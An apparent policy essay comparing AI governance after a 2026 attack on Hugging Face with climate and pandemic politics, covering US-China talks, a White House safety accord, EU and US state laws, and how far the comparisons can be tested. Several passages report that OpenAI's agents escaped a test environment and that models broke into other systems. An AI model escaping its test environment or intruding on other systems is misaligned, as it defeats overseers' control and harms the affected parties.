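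The climate comparison fits the UN Security Council so far, though the United States and China have switched sides. In 2021, the United States voted for the draft resolution on climate, while China warned against treating climate as a security issue. On AI, China asks for more international governance and the United States leads the resistance to it. The United States also leads in frontier AI, so its resistance fits the prediction that countries with the most to lose from limits will oppose them. China, which complains about American export controls, has less to lose from rules that would also bind the United States.

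It is slightly too early to rule out the pandemic comparison. In 2020, the Security Council passed its first resolution on COVID-19 five months after the WHO declared an emergency. OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on 21 July 2026, so the same delay would last until 21 December.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed to resume talks two months before the attack on Hugging Face. When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi decided to set up a dialogue between their governments. This ended a two-year break in direct talks on AI safety, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The attack therefore can't explain the decision, although it may have added urgency.

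Both countries then signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 ministers' meeting in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. At the September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

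Analysts who spoke to ABC News didn't expect much cooperation soon. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said the United States and China both wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)).

In a speech in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had established the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. He expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue had held a formal session by the end of the month.

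Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this promise. China's official account said only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, former Biden administration official Chris McGuire wants agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and put modest limits on American capabilities. The two governments have announced no agreement that goes that far.

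The closest parallel to the warning channel in the older cases is the International Health Regulations, which specify when a government must report an outbreak. For AI, officials have referred only in general terms to incidents that affect national security, so each government could decide for itself that an embarrassing accident does not qualify.

Neither comparison predicted this combination of talks and rivalry. Limits on chip exports put the nation first, as the pandemic comparison predicts, but governments hoarded masks because they were short of them, whereas the United States has many more advanced chips than it is willing to sell to China. It also began restricting sales in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

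### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord describes four layers of checks:

1. Companies monitor what their models can do during training and use, and make sure that the models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
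3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

The accord's concern about models that break into other systems clearly reflects the summer's incidents, which prompted it. But Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it created no new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore meet it with checks of very different quality.

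Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, though the text allows for lawmakers to adopt parts of it later. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

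In March 2020, the United States declared a national emergency six weeks after the WHO's alarm. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. That is quick for any agreement, but the accord gave the government no new power. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. The new name makes the technology sound more powerful, but he uses it to promote AI. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he called AI "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it".

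### Laws in Europe and the American states

The EU had already adopted binding rules through ordinary legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate uses such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT came out, lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models. The law took effect in August 2024. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these companies and order a model off the market.

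The EU adopted that last power after three years of negotiation, and companies can challenge its use in court. The same power would look exceptional if a leader announced it in a crisis. The EU's procedure therefore fits the climate comparison, while the timing doesn't fit the pandemic one, because lawmakers gave officials the power before the shock.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in September 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. A year later, he signed a weaker law that requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

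These laws seem to be a mild form of risk-based securitization, because they single out a few developers on the ground that their products could cause a catastrophe. Most other state laws on AI are ordinary politics. In 2025, state lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Many covered topics such as faked videos.

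The technology industry and the White House prefer a single national standard. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Connecticut's governor still signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the trade group CCIA asked him to veto it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

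The White House had more success in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a law much like California's, and a House committee passed it without dissent. In February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Four months later, Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote, though AI was not the only issue. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

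Fiefia also opposes a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in a debate (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). AI has recently changed fast enough to support his point, whereas climate legislation could withstand such a delay much better.

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have stopped states from adding certain duties for AI developers, but one of its sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, also bipartisan, two days after OpenAI's admission. Under the bill, a company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day.

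The kill switch bill probably would not have covered the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that included an unreleased model. Lawmakers can correct these gaps, but the gaps show why a quick response to one accident may not cover the next.

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The October polls had found much less interest in AI, but the exit poll's figure also included data centres.

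Democrats have 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats. They would need 60 senators to end a filibuster, and 67 senators and about 290 representatives to override a veto. Trump can therefore block most AI laws until January 2029 unless many Republicans vote to override him. Lau and colleagues think that states may act faster than Congress.

### Exceptional words and exceptional measures

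By late 2026, powerful people were calling AI a threat to survival. The UN secretary-general named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside climate change and inequality. Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. The table compares these statements with the measures governments had adopted or proposed.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Legally binding? | Exceptional? |
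|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most capable models | In force | Yes | Some of the powers, but not the procedure |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | Yes | No |
| White House accord | Signed | No | No |
| US–China incident channel | Being set up | No | Unusual between rivals, but gives nobody new powers |
| American limits on chip sales to China | In force since 2022 | Yes | Yes, but aimed at a rival |
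| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | If passed | Yes |

No government appears to have used emergency powers in response to the July attack. So the language is exceptional, but the measures against loss of control are mostly ordinary or voluntary. The prediction that governments would speak of risk holds for the laws and most ministers, but not for Guterres, Bengio or the company heads, who used the language of threat.

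Limits on chip sales are the clearest exception. The United States used national security powers to stop private companies from selling some of their best chips to an entire country, which would be hard to justify in ordinary trade policy. But the referent object here is the nation, and the danger is Chinese power. After a scandal at Nvidia in November, members of both parties wanted stricter limits. These might slow the development of frontier AI in China, but they would not stop an American model from escaping its test environment.

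Paris School scholars would also count routine practices, such as incident reports and export licences, as securitization. However, lockdowns were a different kind of measure from routine practices such as the WHO's reporting rules, and nothing comparable to a lockdown has happened with AI.

### What neither comparison predicted

Neither comparison fully fits the AI companies. Oil companies never asked the Security Council to restrain them, and nobody profits from making a virus more infectious. By September 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies had asked governments for limits, employees had published their own appeal, and both companies had paused some of their work. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic "will slow down as much as necessary" to make its technology safe.

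The closest precedent is DuPont's support for limits on ozone-damaging chemicals, but unlike DuPont, AI companies have no substitute to sell. They gain from being seen as responsible, and might gain from rules that hold back competitors, but a real slowdown would cost them money. The voluntary pauses also came faster than any law. In a pandemic, governments imposed restrictions that many businesses opposed, whereas AI companies restricted themselves while the American government argued against slowing down.

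If AI risk were like climate change, the industry and its government would resist limits together, as they often have in oil-producing countries. In the American debate on AI, they partly disagree, and the companies also disagree among themselves, which makes it harder to say who resists limits. The industry's trade group fights state laws, while Anthropic's chief executive asks for federal laws that would let states set stricter rules.

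A voluntary pause is also a poor test of either comparison, because it shows what companies will do while they are still free to change their minds. If a competitor pulled several months ahead, they might end the pause, and no government could stop them.

### How much the test can show

A correct prediction is strong evidence only if it would probably have been wrong without the comparison. The Security Council debates many subjects without making a binding decision. Suppose it would do so for a new danger 80 per cent of the time if AI politics doesn't follow climate change, and 95 per cent of the time if it does. Someone who began with even odds would update them like this:

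0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54

Four Council meetings without a resolution should therefore raise that person's confidence in the climate comparison only from 50 to 54 per cent. Emergency powers within weeks of an accident would be much stronger evidence for the pandemic comparison. If they had a 60 per cent chance under that comparison and a 5 per cent chance otherwise, the same calculation would raise confidence in it from 50 to 92 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show how little support the climate comparison gets from its best results, which were easy to predict.

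The predictions also came after most of the events. Anyone writing them in late 2026 already knows that the Council kept meeting and that the EU passed a law, and can choose the features of climate politics that match. "Regulation grows slowly" is vague enough to fit almost any new technology. A fairer test would use predictions published in 2023, but the writers who compared AI with climate change or pandemics then mostly recommended policies rather than predicting events.

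The attack on Hugging Face may also have been too small to test the pandemic comparison. It killed nobody, and most governments outside China took forceful measures against COVID-19 only after hospitals in Italy were overwhelmed. On this view, July 2026 was more like January 2020, when few people outside China had caught the virus. That is a reasonable defence, but supporters of the comparison can't use it after every incident. They would have to say in advance how much harm, such as a cyberattack that closes hospitals in several cities for a week, should bring emergency measures.

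AI politics is a single, ongoing case, and less than five months passed between the attack and early December. If Congress took as long to respond as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it would pass a law in December 2027. By then, the new Congress will have sat for almost a year, New York's law will be in force, and Britain's G20 presidency will have ended.
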